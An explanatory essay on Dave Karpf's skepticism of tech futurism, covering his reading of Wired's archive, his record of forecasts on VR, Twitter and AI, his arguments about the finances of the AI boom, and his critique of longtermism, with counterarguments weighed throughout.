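# Dave Karpf's skepticism of AI hype, longtermism and tech futurism

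## Who is Dave Karpf, and how does he judge claims about the future?

Dave Karpf is an American political scientist who studies internet politics and the history of predictions about digital technology. He is an associate professor in the School of Media and Public Affairs at George Washington University, and he writes a newsletter, *The Future, Now and Then*, that is mostly critical of the technology industry and its investors. His main complaint is that for thirty years Silicon Valley has asked the public to judge it by what it says it is about to do, and that hardly anyone checks later whether it did it.

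In recent years much of his criticism has been about generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, code or other content. He also argues with people who think about where AI may lead in the long run. They use the term "existential risk" for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and effort do the most good. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then.

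Karpf started out in environmental organizing. According to George Washington University's faculty page, *David Karpf*, he directed the student wing of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, in 1999, sat on the club's board from 2004 to 2010, and earned a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2009. Oxford University Press published his two academic books, both about activists. *The MoveOn Effect* (2012) compares advocacy groups that grew up on the internet with older ones like the Sierra Club. *Analytic Activism* (2016) is about how the newer groups use data on their members to work out tactics.

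Karpf finished writing his second book in late 2015, and it came out a month after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. He told Justin Hendrix (2022), in the interview *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley*, that it arrived in a very different world from the one he had written it for. This led him to think about how people had expected the internet to change society, and which of those changes had happened.

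### Reading twenty-five years of *Wired*

In 2018 Karpf read 25 years of *Wired*, the magazine that has covered (and often cheered) the digital revolution since 1993, cover to cover in about six weeks. He then wrote about the project for the magazine's October 2018 issue, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *David Karpf* notes. Later he started again from the beginning for a book. On that second reading, according to (Roughly) Daily's *Follow the money*, he reached the January 2000 issue, in which experts and celebrities guessed at the future, some of them well and some badly.

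Karpf had not expected to find a slowdown in technological change. In the 1990s people talked about "internet time", the idea that the internet changes so much faster than the rest of society that regulators cannot keep up and should not try. Karpf thinks they were partly right for ten or fifteen years, since the internet of 1996 was very different from the internet of 1993. But from roughly 2008 on, after the iPhone, he found *Wired*'s writers announcing the same revolutions again and again. In 2011 they were excited about 3D printing and Bitcoin. In 2022, he told Hendrix, 3D printing was still niche and enthusiasts were still calling Bitcoin the future. He also cites wearable devices such as Google Glass, though that example is weaker, because smartwatches and wireless earphones did sell in large numbers. He attributes the slowdown partly to market power, since Facebook bought the competitors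 that might otherwise have displaced it.

Karpf returns most often to the failed forecast in "The Long Boom", a 1997 *Wired* cover story by the futurists Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, which he assigns to his students every semester. Schwartz and Leyden predicted 25 years of prosperity and freedom for the whole world. They expected Russia to have the basis of a solid economy by about 2005, fossil fuels to become clean, and people to land on Mars by 2020. They also expected Americans who saw their own prospects improving to become generous toward those left behind. A sidebar listed ten things that might prevent this future, including a kleptocratic Russia and an uncontrollable plague. Karpf observes in *The Curse of the Long Boom* that more or less all ten happened.

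Leyden does not accept that the forecast failed. In a retrospective some 25 years later, he granted that all ten spoilers had appeared in some form, and that he had been wrong about Mars and too hopeful about the climate. But he held that the main story had played out anyway. The internet had grown from 25 million users to 4 billion, and China had lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty. These were important things to get right, and Karpf passes over them rather quickly. His criticism of the social predictions, about shared gains and a new generosity, is stronger. Leyden also declared in the retrospective that American politics had tipped toward progressivism and that the era of Reagan and Trump had ended in 2020. Karpf found this wildly implausible, and Trump's return to office has since proved him right.

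In *Predicting the Future of Technology and Power*, a conversation between Karpf, Jackson and Miller published by the Social Science Research Council, Karpf says the biggest reason such predictions fail is that forecasters ignore how people who already hold power will respond to a new technology, and how the need to make money in the short term will warp its development. He thinks popular writing about the technological future encourages this omission because it makes heroes of inventors and assumes inequality can be dealt with later, and because there is a lot of money in promoting the next company to sell shares. He also faults Leyden and Schwartz for deciding to be optimistic first and building their scenario afterward.

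This account is plausible, but it cannot be established from an archive like *Wired*'s. The magazine collected the loudest optimists of the period, so its archive contains many failed predictions whatever the cause. Karpf also has no comparison group of sober forecasters who considered power and made better predictions.

### The newsletter and the book

Karpf began the newsletter in June 2021 to work out ideas for a book on this history. The title was partly a joke about how seldom he expected to write. After missing some deadlines in July 2022 he made himself publish something every week, and by June 2026 he had published more than 200 further posts and had over 10,000 readers (Karpf, 2026, *The Future, Now and Then, Then and Now*). He writes about Elon Musk, cryptocurrency, the AI boom, the climate movement, the decline of journalism, and what extreme wealth does to democracy.

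Karpf published his newsletter on Substack until early 2026. He left after the company made a deal with Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet money on future events. According to Sources' *Prediction markets are invading everything*, writers can embed live market data in their posts, and Polymarket pays selected writers to do it. Ernie (2026), in *Betting Against Substack*, quotes Karpf calling this "noxious for society and particularly toxic for writers." Karpf announced his departure on February 20 and reopened the newsletter on March 3 on Beehiiv, a rival service. He has probably lost readers because of the move. About 20 people unsubscribe after each post, as before, but now only two to six new readers replace them. He had noticed growth slowing well before he left, and suspects that chatbots and AI search are drawing people away from independent sites in general.

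As for the book, Karpf (2024), in *Some Personal News*, announced in April 2024 that Norton would publish it, and the title at that point was *Why the Future Never Arrives*. That title seems to be gone. NetGalley's page for *Vaporware, Inc.* lists a book by Karpf with the subtitle *How Silicon Valley Sells the Future to Control the Present*, due on January 12, 2027, which matches the January date he has given his readers. (Vaporware is the industry's word for a product that a company announces and never delivers.)

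### Technological pragmatism

Someone who spends years on failed predictions might be expected to end up a pessimist. Karpf says he is more of a "worrier", and that pessimists about technology tend to get caught up in moral panics. He found a better name for his position in a 2005 essay by James Carey, a scholar of communication, who was writing after the crash of internet stocks in 2000. Carey went back to the American pragmatist philosophers of the nineteenth century and took from them the thought that nothing guarantees that things will turn out well. Karpf, in *On Technological Optimism and Technological Pragmatism*, an essay of early 2023, turns this into three sets of questions to ask about any new technology:

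1. How does it actually work, and what can and can't it do at present?
2. How are people and institutions likely to fit it into what they already do? What will it amplify or disrupt, and how will money and power warp its use?
3. Who is in a position to change that course, and by what means?

The questions are about the present and the near future, which people can plan for. Karpf thinks talk about the distant future is mostly storytelling.

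Karpf criticizes optimists for treating optimism as a duty. Stewart Brand, a writer who influenced much of early internet culture, argued in *Wired* in 1995 that people who believe things are getting better will invest in the future, while people who believe things are getting worse will grab what they can. Karpf answers that the reverse is just as likely. People who are sure of progress may grab everything without guilt because they assume everyone will be fine, and people who expect hard times may save for them. Neither man offers evidence about how people behave, so the exchange doesn't settle who is right, but Karpf only needs to show that optimism is no substitute for a plan. He used the same three questions again in October 2023 in *Why Can't Our Tech Billionaires Learn Anything New?*, his reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

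Karpf's questions are good, but they don't guarantee good answers. In the same 2023 essay, he says the pragmatic view of nuclear power is that it isn't practical anytime soon, for many "good, non-ideological reasons", but he lists none of them. Brand, who also calls himself a pragmatist, supports nuclear power. Since both claim to be pragmatists, the label can't settle their disagreement, and they would have to argue about costs and building times.

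Despite this pragmatism, Karpf makes forecasts all the time and thinks other people should too. He borrows the writer Dan Davies's maxim that if you don't make predictions, you'll never know what to be surprised by. Karpf adds that people who retrofit their predictions to have been right all along will never learn anything. On this view, a forecast is mainly a way to find the limits of your own understanding, so a wrong one can be more useful than a right one.

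### Virtual reality, 2021 to 2026

His best-known forecast is about virtual reality (VR). In the summer of 2021 he published an essay in *Wired*, "Virtual Reality Is the Rich White Kid of Technology". It compared VR to a rich child with famous parents who keeps advancing despite his failures because everyone judges him on his potential. As Karpf was finishing the essay, Mark Zuckerberg said that within about five years people would see Facebook, soon to rename itself Meta, as primarily a "metaverse" company. The metaverse was to be a shared virtual world that people would enter for work and play.

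Karpf had not yet written about pragmatism, but the essay closely follows its first two questions: what could the technology do, and how would people use it? He thought VR could do quite a lot. Headsets had become light and affordable, hundreds of VR games were doing fairly well, and engineers had basically solved the technical problems. But he found very little that people would use it for. Swinging a virtual sword gets tiring, a virtual visit to the Grand Canyon isn't a vacation, and after a year of pandemic video calls, few people wanted meetings that took up more of their attention. He called the industry's mistake the "Field of Dreams fallacy", after the film about a man who builds a baseball field in the belief that people will come.

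Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset maker Oculus, got angry with Karpf on social media, and others in the industry said it was too soon to judge. Rony Abovitz, the founder of the headset company Magic Leap, bet him that the metaverse would arrive within five years. Karpf recalls the stake as a steak dinner, but he can't check because he has deleted his Twitter account. Hendrix raised a better objection in 2022: huge numbers of people already spent time in three-dimensional games such as *Fortnite*, so perhaps there was demand. Karpf replied that the most popular games were not VR games, and that companies were spending billions on VR to make millions. He also said that he might look like an idiot in ten years.

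The money worried him most, because spending on that scale, and the engineers it pays for, might change the outcome. This concern falls under his third question, about who can alter a technology's course, and in 2021 it was a reason to doubt his forecast.

Meta spent more than $80 billion on the metaverse without making it succeed, and Karpf (2026) declared the project dead in *The Metaverse Exits Its Weekend-at-Bernie's Phase*, a post of March 20. The headsets of 2026 were better and cheaper than those of 2021, as he had predicted, but people were not using them for much. They had tried the metaverse, got bored and left. Karpf told Abovitz that he thought he was owed some food, though the bet still had a few months to run.

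The result is some evidence for Karpf's view that people had never much wanted VR. In 2021 it was hard to tell whether the obstacle was poor hardware or a lack of interest, but better hardware didn't bring people in. Still, this is a single case, and one he chose to revisit himself. He had also worded the essay cautiously, saying that VR "might" turn out to be a gimmick like 3D television and that he wasn't sure what people would do with it. Most products that companies promote as the next revolution probably don't become one, so a person who doubted every one of them would have a good record without any method. A harder test of Karpf's questions is whether they can pick out the technologies that do catch on.

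### Forecasts he got wrong

His record on that test is weaker. In the 2022 interview with Hendrix, he discussed three futures that Silicon Valley was selling: the metaverse, cryptocurrency, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He saw no major recent breakthrough behind any of them, though he said AI had the most legitimate claim to one. He called OpenAI's new picture generator a fun toy that wasted energy. Less than six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. By March 2026, he was writing that people were getting addicted to chatbots and warning his readers not to treat generative AI as another metaverse.

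He had earlier made the opposite mistake. In a 2012 article on research methods, he wrote that the internet of 2022 would surely be radically different from that of 2012. When he checked, the main companies were the same, plus TikTok. That error is a large part of why he now distrusts claims that everything is speeding up.

In March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Karpf predicted that the company would last about six more months. It was losing money, and it faced lawsuits from employees whom Musk had dismissed without severance pay, as well as fines from American and European regulators that Karpf guessed would run to billions of dollars. He thought Musk would then declare bankruptcy and blame the government. In *On Elon Musk and Legal Arbitrage*, Karpf (2026) says plainly that he was wrong. The employees' suit did not settle until August 2025. The European Union announced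 a fine in December 2025, but it was closer to $100 million than $1 billion. The incoming Trump administration dropped the other regulatory investigations, after Musk had spent about $278 million on the 2024 election.

Karpf concludes that courts and regulators are slow, and that rich people can profit from the delay. He also says he "wasn't wrong" about the lawsuits and the fines, only naive about the timing. That is a little generous to himself, since most of the fines never came, and it is close to the retrofitting he complains of in Leyden. His larger error was not thinking hard enough about how a very powerful man would respond, a mistake he had identified in other people years before.

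## Why does he think AI is oversold, and is he right?

Karpf makes two claims about AI. He thinks the technology is less capable than its promoters said it would be by now, and that its rapid improvement is coming to an end. He also thinks the business doesn't make financial sense, because AI companies spend far more than their customers would ever pay and cover the difference by raising money from investors on promises about the future. Either claim could be true without the other, since a technology can work very well and still ruin the people who funded it. Events so far count against the first claim and haven't settled the second.

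### Naive AI futurism and the S-curve

Karpf wrote *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* about a week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He thought the release had damaged what he called naive AI futurism, the belief that recent progress will simply continue. To naive AI futurists, today's products matter only as signs of what is coming. They give little weight to chatbots making things up, or to companies not seeing the productivity gains they paid for, because the new model is better than the last one. His examples include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. Aschenbrenner said this only required "believing in straight lines on a graph."

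Karpf thinks the industry depends on this belief, because nobody can justify the spending if next year's AI is only a modest upgrade on a chatbot that writes things for you. GPT-5 looked to him like a modest upgrade, about as far ahead of GPT-4 as one iPhone is ahead of the last.

He makes the argument with two graphs. In the first, a line rises steeply, and anyone extending it would expect enormous growth. The second zooms out to show that the same line is the bottom left of an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

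The mathematics partly supports him. The usual formula for an S-curve is L/(1 + e^(−k(t−m))), where L is the ceiling, k is the speed, t is time and m is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly L·e^(k(t−m)), which is exponential growth. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint a little later gives practically the same curve in that period. So Aschenbrenner can't infer from early data that growth will continue, but Karpf can't infer where the ceiling is either, and one disappointing release is not much evidence that growth is levelling off.

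Karpf also shifts partway through from what AI can do to how many people use it. He calls the leveling off a standard story about the diffusion of innovations, meaning how many people take up a new product. Adoption has to level off because there are only so many people, but nobody knows where the limit is on what AI can do, or whether it is close.

He also argues in the essay that he is holding AI only to the standards its promoters set, a point he puts in capital letters. Ethan Mollick, a business professor whom Karpf counts among AI's biggest boosters, had praised GPT-5 and recalled that eight months earlier AI couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry". Karpf replied that GPT-5 couldn't count the Bs in "blueberry", and that it still made things up, a fault that boosters had called temporary. He compares GPT-5 to Apple's Vision Pro headset, which was very impressive compared with a rival headset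 but a big disappointment after a year of promises from its fans.

That is a fair way to judge the promoters, but it's a poor measure of how fast the technology is improving, since a model can fall short of Altman's promises and still be far better than the one before. Some of the promises also weren't due yet, including Aschenbrenner's, which was for 2027.

### What happened after GPT-5

The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, is an unusually good test of the slowdown because it launched in July 2025, a month before Karpf's essay. The best score at launch was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026).

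A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so every benchmark eventually produces its own S-curve. Open problems are a better check because nobody has the answers. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how the number of steps needed to multiply two very large matrices grows with their size. Andreas Maier notes that decades of human work had only narrowed down the answer ("Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2", November 2026).

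On these measures, the slowdown Karpf inferred did not happen. Mathematics is a favorable case for AI because a computer can often check the answer, and a model that proves theorems may still do accounting badly. So his remark that AI couldn't replace your doctor or lawyer has to be judged on other evidence. But he was misled when he treated GPT-5 as a sign of AI's whole trajectory.

He also wrote that the story of exponential progress had become much harder to sell to investors. At the time, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. By June 2026 it was worth $852 billion and its rival Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

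### Claude Code and the turn to demand

By January 2026 many writers and academics were excited about Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Casey Newton, a technology journalist who had never programmed anything more complicated than a basic web page, writes in Platformer's *Claude Code for writers* that he made a good personal website in about an hour. Mollick asked the tool to create a business that would earn him $1,000 a month with no effort. It ran on its own for 74 minutes and built a working site that sold packs of AI prompts for $39.

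Karpf hadn't tried Claude Code when he wrote *What comes next, if Claude Code is as good as people say*, but he granted Mollick's account for the sake of argument and asked how long the $1,000 would last. He thought it wouldn't last long, because everyone else can type the same request. In his scenario, a few people make money in the first month and boast about it, millions of nearly identical sites appear in the second, and by the fourth Anthropic and Google are selling agents that help people wade through the junk.

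This is ordinary economics about markets that anyone can enter, and the argument works better if the AI is good. But it leaves out the buyers. If competition drives the price of something useful down to nothing, the sellers lose their income but everyone else gets it for free, so the argument is gloomy only if the products are junk, as Karpf assumes most will be.

Karpf expects something similar in research, drawing on the political scientist Henry Farrell's discussion of a *Nature* article by Evans and co-authors. They found that scientists who use AI publish more, are cited more and win promotion sooner, while AI-aided research as a whole narrows to fewer topics. Farrell cautions that these are associations, and he is more hopeful than Karpf that institutions can counteract this trend.

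By February, Karpf's doubts had moved from what AI can do to what people want from it. His working premise in *You Can't Make Me Vibecode* was that coding agents were a "step-change". That is very different from comparing GPT-5 to a new iPhone, though neither post revisits the earlier essay.

Karpf compares vibecoding, making software by describing it to an AI, with Linux, the free operating system. In 1999 the novelist Neal Stephenson argued that Linux was better and cheaper than Windows or Apple's system. Karpf read this years later and was convinced, but he never learned Linux. Much of the web now runs on open-source software, but most people never wanted to tinker with their computers. When Karpf asked his students which apps they would like to vibecode, one eventually suggested a closet organizer, then said she would rather just download it. He concludes that enthusiasts offer empowerment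 when most people want convenience. He expected growth to slow abruptly once the tools had spread through the software world.

Some early evidence fits this. In February and March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists for *Coding agents in the social sciences* and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Respondents were also more optimistic about AI helping to write publishable papers than about its effect on the social sciences as a whole, which is close to Farrell's worry. But the S-curve problem applies here too, because we can't tell from a single snapshot of a new kind of tool whether adoption is levelling off at 20% or just starting to climb.

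Karpf later supplied a counterexample himself. In May he approvingly described a student he advises who had used Claude Code to make flash cards for a biology exam. The student apparently chose vibecoding because it was a convenient way to help him pass biology, not because he wanted a new relationship with his computer.

Karpf's view of AI in his own field is also mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Can AI Replace Social Science Researchers?*, accepts that AI is useful for research and suggests that it has probably killed the journal article as the main unit of academic work, which he thinks may be no great loss. He also says that anyone who thinks Claude Code is a better social scientist than they are stopped asking interesting questions some time ago. Some people who have used Claude Code would find this too hasty. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, called it a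 "game-changer" for social scientists after spending more than a year mostly looking for things AI tools couldn't do. Grossmann (2026), in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, interviewed Andy Hall, who had used AI to design and carry out an extension of one of his papers in an hour, and then compared it with an extension done by hand. As of mid-February, Karpf still hadn't tried Claude Code, although the first question he asks about any technology is how it works.

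In September 2026 he summed up his position by saying that AI isn't vaporware, but the AI future "ABSOLUTELY is". Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, complains that since about 2022 people have used "AI" to mean spam filters, the most advanced models and machines that don't exist. He cites a *New York Times* essay by A.J. Jacobs, who tried to live without AI for 48 hours and found that he had to give up email. Karpf is right that this vagueness helps the industry, because the everyday uses make the imaginary ones more credible. But things keep moving out of the imaginary category, as AI that solves famous open problems has done since he wrote about GPT-5.

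### From the free trial to Enron

Karpf's argument about money is older and does not depend on AI progress stalling. In *Money Will Kill ChatGPT’s Magic*, published in *The Atlantic* three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Karpf (2022) conceded that AI had become "startlingly good" that year, but he thought people were wrong to imagine a future in which such tools would be free for everyone. ChatGPT was expensive for OpenAI to offer for free. In a newsletter post about the article, *What happens after the ChatGPT free-trial period ends?*, he called the free period a marketing campaign that would also create a constituency to defend the product against regulators. He advised looking at revenue, because industries build toward it over time.

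In January 2024, Karpf asked why investors were willing to wait for profits. Technology shares had crashed in 2022 and then rebounded, with Amazon falling from $170 to $84 and recovering to $152. Yet the industry had drawn embarrassing headlines throughout 2023, and AI was still losing money. *Silicon Valley runs on Futurity* credits the recovery to "futurity", the promise of a coming technological future, which companies use to win investment and attention now. The crash had briefly led investors to judge technology companies like ordinary businesses, and AI made the companies feel like the future again.

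His list of share prices only loosely supports this. Uber more than doubled in 2023 and Bitcoin rose from about $16,600 to $42,600, and neither rise had much to do with chatbots. Something broader was lifting risky investments, and he doesn't separate its effect from AI's.

In "It's Giving Enron", from October 2025, Karpf considers how a boom like this ends. He thinks people tell three stories about the dot-com crash of 2000. In the first, investors overpaid for startups with no business model, such as Pets.com. In the second, telecom companies such as Global Crossing laid far too much fiber-optic cable and went bankrupt, leaving the cable for others to buy cheaply. The third is about Enron, the energy company whose accounts were so complicated that bankers mistook fraud for innovation. Altman has said AI is in a bubble, but he means the Pets.com kind, in which OpenAI would be the next Amazon.

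Karpf saw all three in AI, and increasingly the Enron story. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had said it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's products. OpenAI had also agreed to buy $78 billion of chips from AMD, in a deal that would give OpenAI 10% of AMD. Karpf says such deals aren't necessarily fraud. But he expects people to write books about how two companies convinced investors they had created $200 billion by passing $100 billion back and forth, when the net effect was zero.

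Zero isn't quite right, because Nvidia makes the chips and OpenAI gets them, so in effect Nvidia swaps chips for a share of OpenAI. That could be a good trade if OpenAI succeeds, but if it fails, Nvidia has given the chips away, and the sales that impressed its shareholders were never evidence of outside demand. The main danger is that one company's failure would hurt all the others at once. Karpf makes a worse slip in the essay when he writes that spending on AI accounts for something like 40% of US economic activity, which would be about $12 trillion a year. He probably meant 40% of economic growth.

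The sociologist Mark Carrigan accepts the Enron comparison but not all of the Global Crossing one. Karpf had said he couldn't see how users who pay between $0 and $20 a month would ever cover the cost of the data centers. In *What kind of AI bubble are we in?*, Carrigan answers that the big technology companies have more savings than they know what to do with, and are betting on who will control computing in the long run, whatever people end up using it for. He doubts that the bet will bankrupt any of the major cloud companies, but is less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. This seems a good reply to Karpf, who treats chatbot subscriptions as the only thing the data centers could ever sell.

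### How AI differs from crypto and the metaverse

Among the technologies he considers bubbles, Karpf is harshest about cryptocurrency and Web3, a proposed version of the internet built on cryptocurrencies and blockchains that investors promoted heavily around 2021 and 2022. In a February 2024 review of *Read Write Own*, a book in favor of Web3 by the investor Chris Dixon, he wrote that its biggest problem was Dixon. When Bitcoin reached $100,000 that December, Karpf said it still had no legitimate use. He thinks its underlying value is roughly zero and that people buy it because other people do. He doesn't expect the price to go to zero soon, so a high price doesn't refute him, and the $2 trillion fall he wrote about in February 2026 didn't prove him right. His claim that it has no legitimate use is easier to test, and it is too strong for crypto as a whole, because some people in countries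 with high inflation save and send money in coins tied to the dollar.

Karpf says AI is a different sort of bubble because it has uses that create economic value. When Meta's metaverse project collapsed, he pointed out that AI differs from the metaverse because people do use chatbots. He also complains that generative AI's finances don't work, that companies push it into jobs it does badly, and that it is wearing away public goods such as the web. Most of these problems come from people and companies relying on AI too much.

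### Who is paying for the computing?

The boom may make sense if people want AI. On *Hard Fork*, the podcast he hosts with Kevin Roose, Newton pointed out in the spring of 2026 that even the biggest companies couldn't keep up with demand. Roose added that skeptics, who used to say that nobody would want enough AI to pay for the data centers, were now asking whether the companies could build enough of them.

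In a May 2026 post, "What Sort of AI Bubble Are We In?", Karpf replies that Roose has confused demand for computing with willingness to pay for it. The biology student pays Anthropic $20 a month, and an extra study guide costs him nothing, so he will make one whenever it seems worth a few minutes of his time. Anthropic pays for the computing. If the guide used $50 worth, Anthropic would lose at least $30 on him that month, but it could still show investors a keen customer and a shortage of chips. Karpf says the student would certainly have written his own flash cards if the guide had cost him $500, and might have done so if it had cost him an extra $20.

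The example shows why heavy use is a poor measure of value when extra use is free. It doesn't show that Anthropic is losing money, because neither Karpf nor the student knows what the study guide cost to produce. If it took $2 of computing, Anthropic made money. Many subscribers presumably use much less than they pay for, as gym members do.

Karpf also says that AI users pay for "practically none" of the computing and would stop using AI if they had to pay the full cost. But in his GPT-5 essay, he quoted Altman telling journalists that OpenAI was profitable on inference (running the models for users), leaving out the cost of training new models. Altman's colleague Brad Lightcap said this was "pretty close." If so, users were paying most of the cost of the computing they used. Altman also said that OpenAI made money on its API, which other companies use to build its models into their products.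 Those customers generally pay by the amount they use, so the student's flat fee isn't a good model of their demand.

Karpf could answer that executives have strong incentives to sound optimistic, that coding agents use far more computing than the chatbots of 2025 did, and that someone has to pay for training. He made the training point well in the GPT-5 essay, arguing that a company that breaks even on one part of its business and loses billions on the rest is supposed to fail. But that argument is about the whole budget and doesn't support "practically none".

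He also describes a flywheel in which companies subsidize heavy use, report the soaring demand to investors, and raise money to subsidize more of it. He concludes that they have no interest in making their models efficient. That conclusion is probably wrong for companies that are short of chips, since a model that needs half the computing can serve twice as many customers.

He mentions that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a model that does nearly everything Claude does at a sixth of the cost. If he is right, that is bad for Anthropic's investors, but it also weakens his forecast about users. They may never have to pay the full price he has in mind, because a cheaper supplier would undercut it.

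### Railroads, broadband or houses

Newton thinks AI looks like the railroad boom, in which investors overbuilt and many lost their money, but the railroads still transformed commerce. Karpf agrees about the overbuilding and the likely crash, but he doubts that AI will be as valuable as railroads. He suggests that broadband is a closer match, because it was useful but had a smaller effect. He also points to the 2008 housing crisis. Houses are obviously valuable, but the crisis still nearly brought down the world economy because banks had created too much debt and too many bad financial products based on them. AI therefore has to be valuable enough to cover what companies have borrowed and spent on it.

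Figures from late 2026 partly support each side. Xinhua (November 2026) reported in "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth" that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with $65.3 billion in net income. Anyone who expected the spending to collapse by now was wrong. But Nvidia sells mostly to the companies that are building data centers, so its results reflect their spending, and Karpf's flywheel would produce the same sales while it lasted.

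Productivity is a better guide to the value AI produces. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines", the economist Jason Furman (November 2026) estimates that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". That favors Karpf for now, but it doesn't rule out Newton's view that businesses take years to work out how to use a new technology. Newton himself says they are still learning.

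Others who watch the finances have become more worried. In *Updating our AI bubble call*, the economist Jared Bernstein wrote in the summer of 2026 that AI spending and valuations had moved further ahead of profits since his first warning, though he doesn't claim to know when a bubble would burst. Zitron, whose work on AI's finances Karpf recommends, says in *Premium* that OpenAI and Anthropic have no path to profitability. According to Fortune, Altman has conceded that corporate customers' concern about excessive AI costs is "fair criticism".

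The blogger dshr (2026) describes a mechanism that Karpf's Enron essay only hints at. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia own stakes in AI companies, and they count the rising value of those stakes as income. Higher valuations raise their reported earnings, which helps raise their share prices. If OpenAI had to sell shares at a lower valuation, these companies would have to report losses, which would help push their share prices down.

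Anthropic's shares began trading on Wall Street on November 19, 2026, according to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). Public companies have to publish audited accounts, so Karpf and his critics will have better evidence than a remark over dinner about who pays for the computing.

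## What does he object to in longtermism, effective altruism and warnings of AI extinction?

In August 2022 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill was promoting *What We Owe the Future*, his book about longtermism. In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, Karpf objected that longtermism gave rich and powerful people an excuse to ignore everyone else alive today. He agreed that people should leave their children a better world and guard against existential risks, and called these ideas simple and uncontroversial.

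As he describes it, longtermists argue that future people matter as much as present people. They add that if humanity spreads through space, there will be trillions upon trillions of future people, whose interests far outweigh ours. So they think we should concentrate on preventing whatever could stop those people from existing, such as asteroid strikes, bioweapons and especially hostile AI.

Some longtermists do go this far. In a paper defending "strong longtermism", MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, wrote that in judging an action we can often begin by ignoring everything it does in the first hundred or even thousand years. In *The Case for Caring About the Year 3000*, Dylan Matthews calls strong longtermism an incredibly strong claim, but he thinks it is not hard to reach such conclusions once you accept that consequences have some moral weight. That seems too quick,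 because you can give consequences some weight and still think that promises, or duties to people nearby, weigh more.

### Present harms and the Jackpot

Karpf takes his title from two novels by William Gibson, in which droughts, crop failures, failing antibiotics and much else kill 80% of the world's people over several decades. The survivors call this the Jackpot. They live in a rich, technologically dazzling and rather empty world.

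Karpf thinks that, on a long enough view, a longtermist would see the Jackpot as a minor setback. The population would recover in another century or two, as it did after the Black Death, and the technology would still be there. He says the same about poverty, racism and (most likely) climate change, which do terrible damage but probably won't end humanity. He fears that billionaires who expect their money to protect them will see the Jackpot as a promising future.

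Karpf also gives the real example of Danny Hillis, a computer engineer who designed a clock that is supposed to run for 10,000 years inside a mountain owned by Jeff Bezos. Hillis had also co-founded a company to speed up cancer research. When *Wired* asked him in 2011 how he could justify spending time on the clock, he said the clock would make more difference to more people over the long run. Karpf concludes that, for anyone who thinks this way, it isn't very important when cancer is cured, because everyone the cure saved will be dead in 500 years anyway.

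Longtermists don't quite believe this, and Karpf grants that Hillis's project and longtermism are different. If people count equally whenever they live, those who die of cancer while waiting for a cure count too, and their deaths still matter 500 years later. The danger is that trillions of other people outweigh them. So a lot depends on how often helping people now competes with protecting the future.

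MacAskill replies that helping future people seldom conflicts with helping people now. In *The Case for Longtermism* (2022), he says there is "remarkable overlap" between the best ways to do each. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people every year, so moving off carbon helps both groups, and he thinks preventing pandemics and nuclear war does too. This is a good reply on climate, Karpf's main example, but a weaker one on racism or Tesla's treatment of its factory workers. Where the two aims do conflict, a strong longtermist has to side with the far future.

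Many effective altruists are not longtermists. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more than the present* (2022) lists mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements and animal welfare among the movement's early causes. Karpf's complaint about neglecting the present doesn't apply to the people who fund these causes.

### Discounting future people

Karpf instead proposes applying a discount rate to the moral worth of future people, so that we owe more to people living 50 years from now than to people living 750 years from now. Economists do the same with money. At a constant yearly rate r, a person t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of a person today. Someone 750 years away counts for about 1/1,700 of a person today at a rate of 1%, and about one four-billionth at 3%.

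Karpf doesn't suggest a number for the discount rate, but he wants it to increase over time, which would give people in the distant future even less weight. At 3%, burying nuclear waste that will kill a billion people in 750 years is less bad than killing one person tomorrow. His rule allows that conclusion, though he would presumably reject it.

He supports the discount with an example from the past. The Black Death killed about half of Europe and nobody mourns the victims now, so he puts the moral worth of past people at effectively zero. A simpler explanation for the lack of mourning is that we can't do anything for them. If someone could go back and stop the plague, hardly anybody would call it a waste of time. We can still affect the future, so the comparison is no reason to discount it.

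Karpf has a stronger reply to MacAskill's example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle. MacAskill says that if a child later cuts herself on the shards, it makes no difference whether this happens in a week or in a century. Karpf replies that if the glass lies there for a century, he would want to know why nobody picked it up, and whether someone defunded the Park Service. Over time the responsibility passes from one hiker to a whole society, and the question changes from how to live morally to how to govern ourselves.

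This is a good reason not to try to manage the next million years ourselves, since later people will have their own public institutions to deal with problems. But it applies only to damage that later people can repair. No one would be left to repair the damage after human extinction, so Karpf's reasoning gives people today more responsibility for preventing it than for almost anything else.

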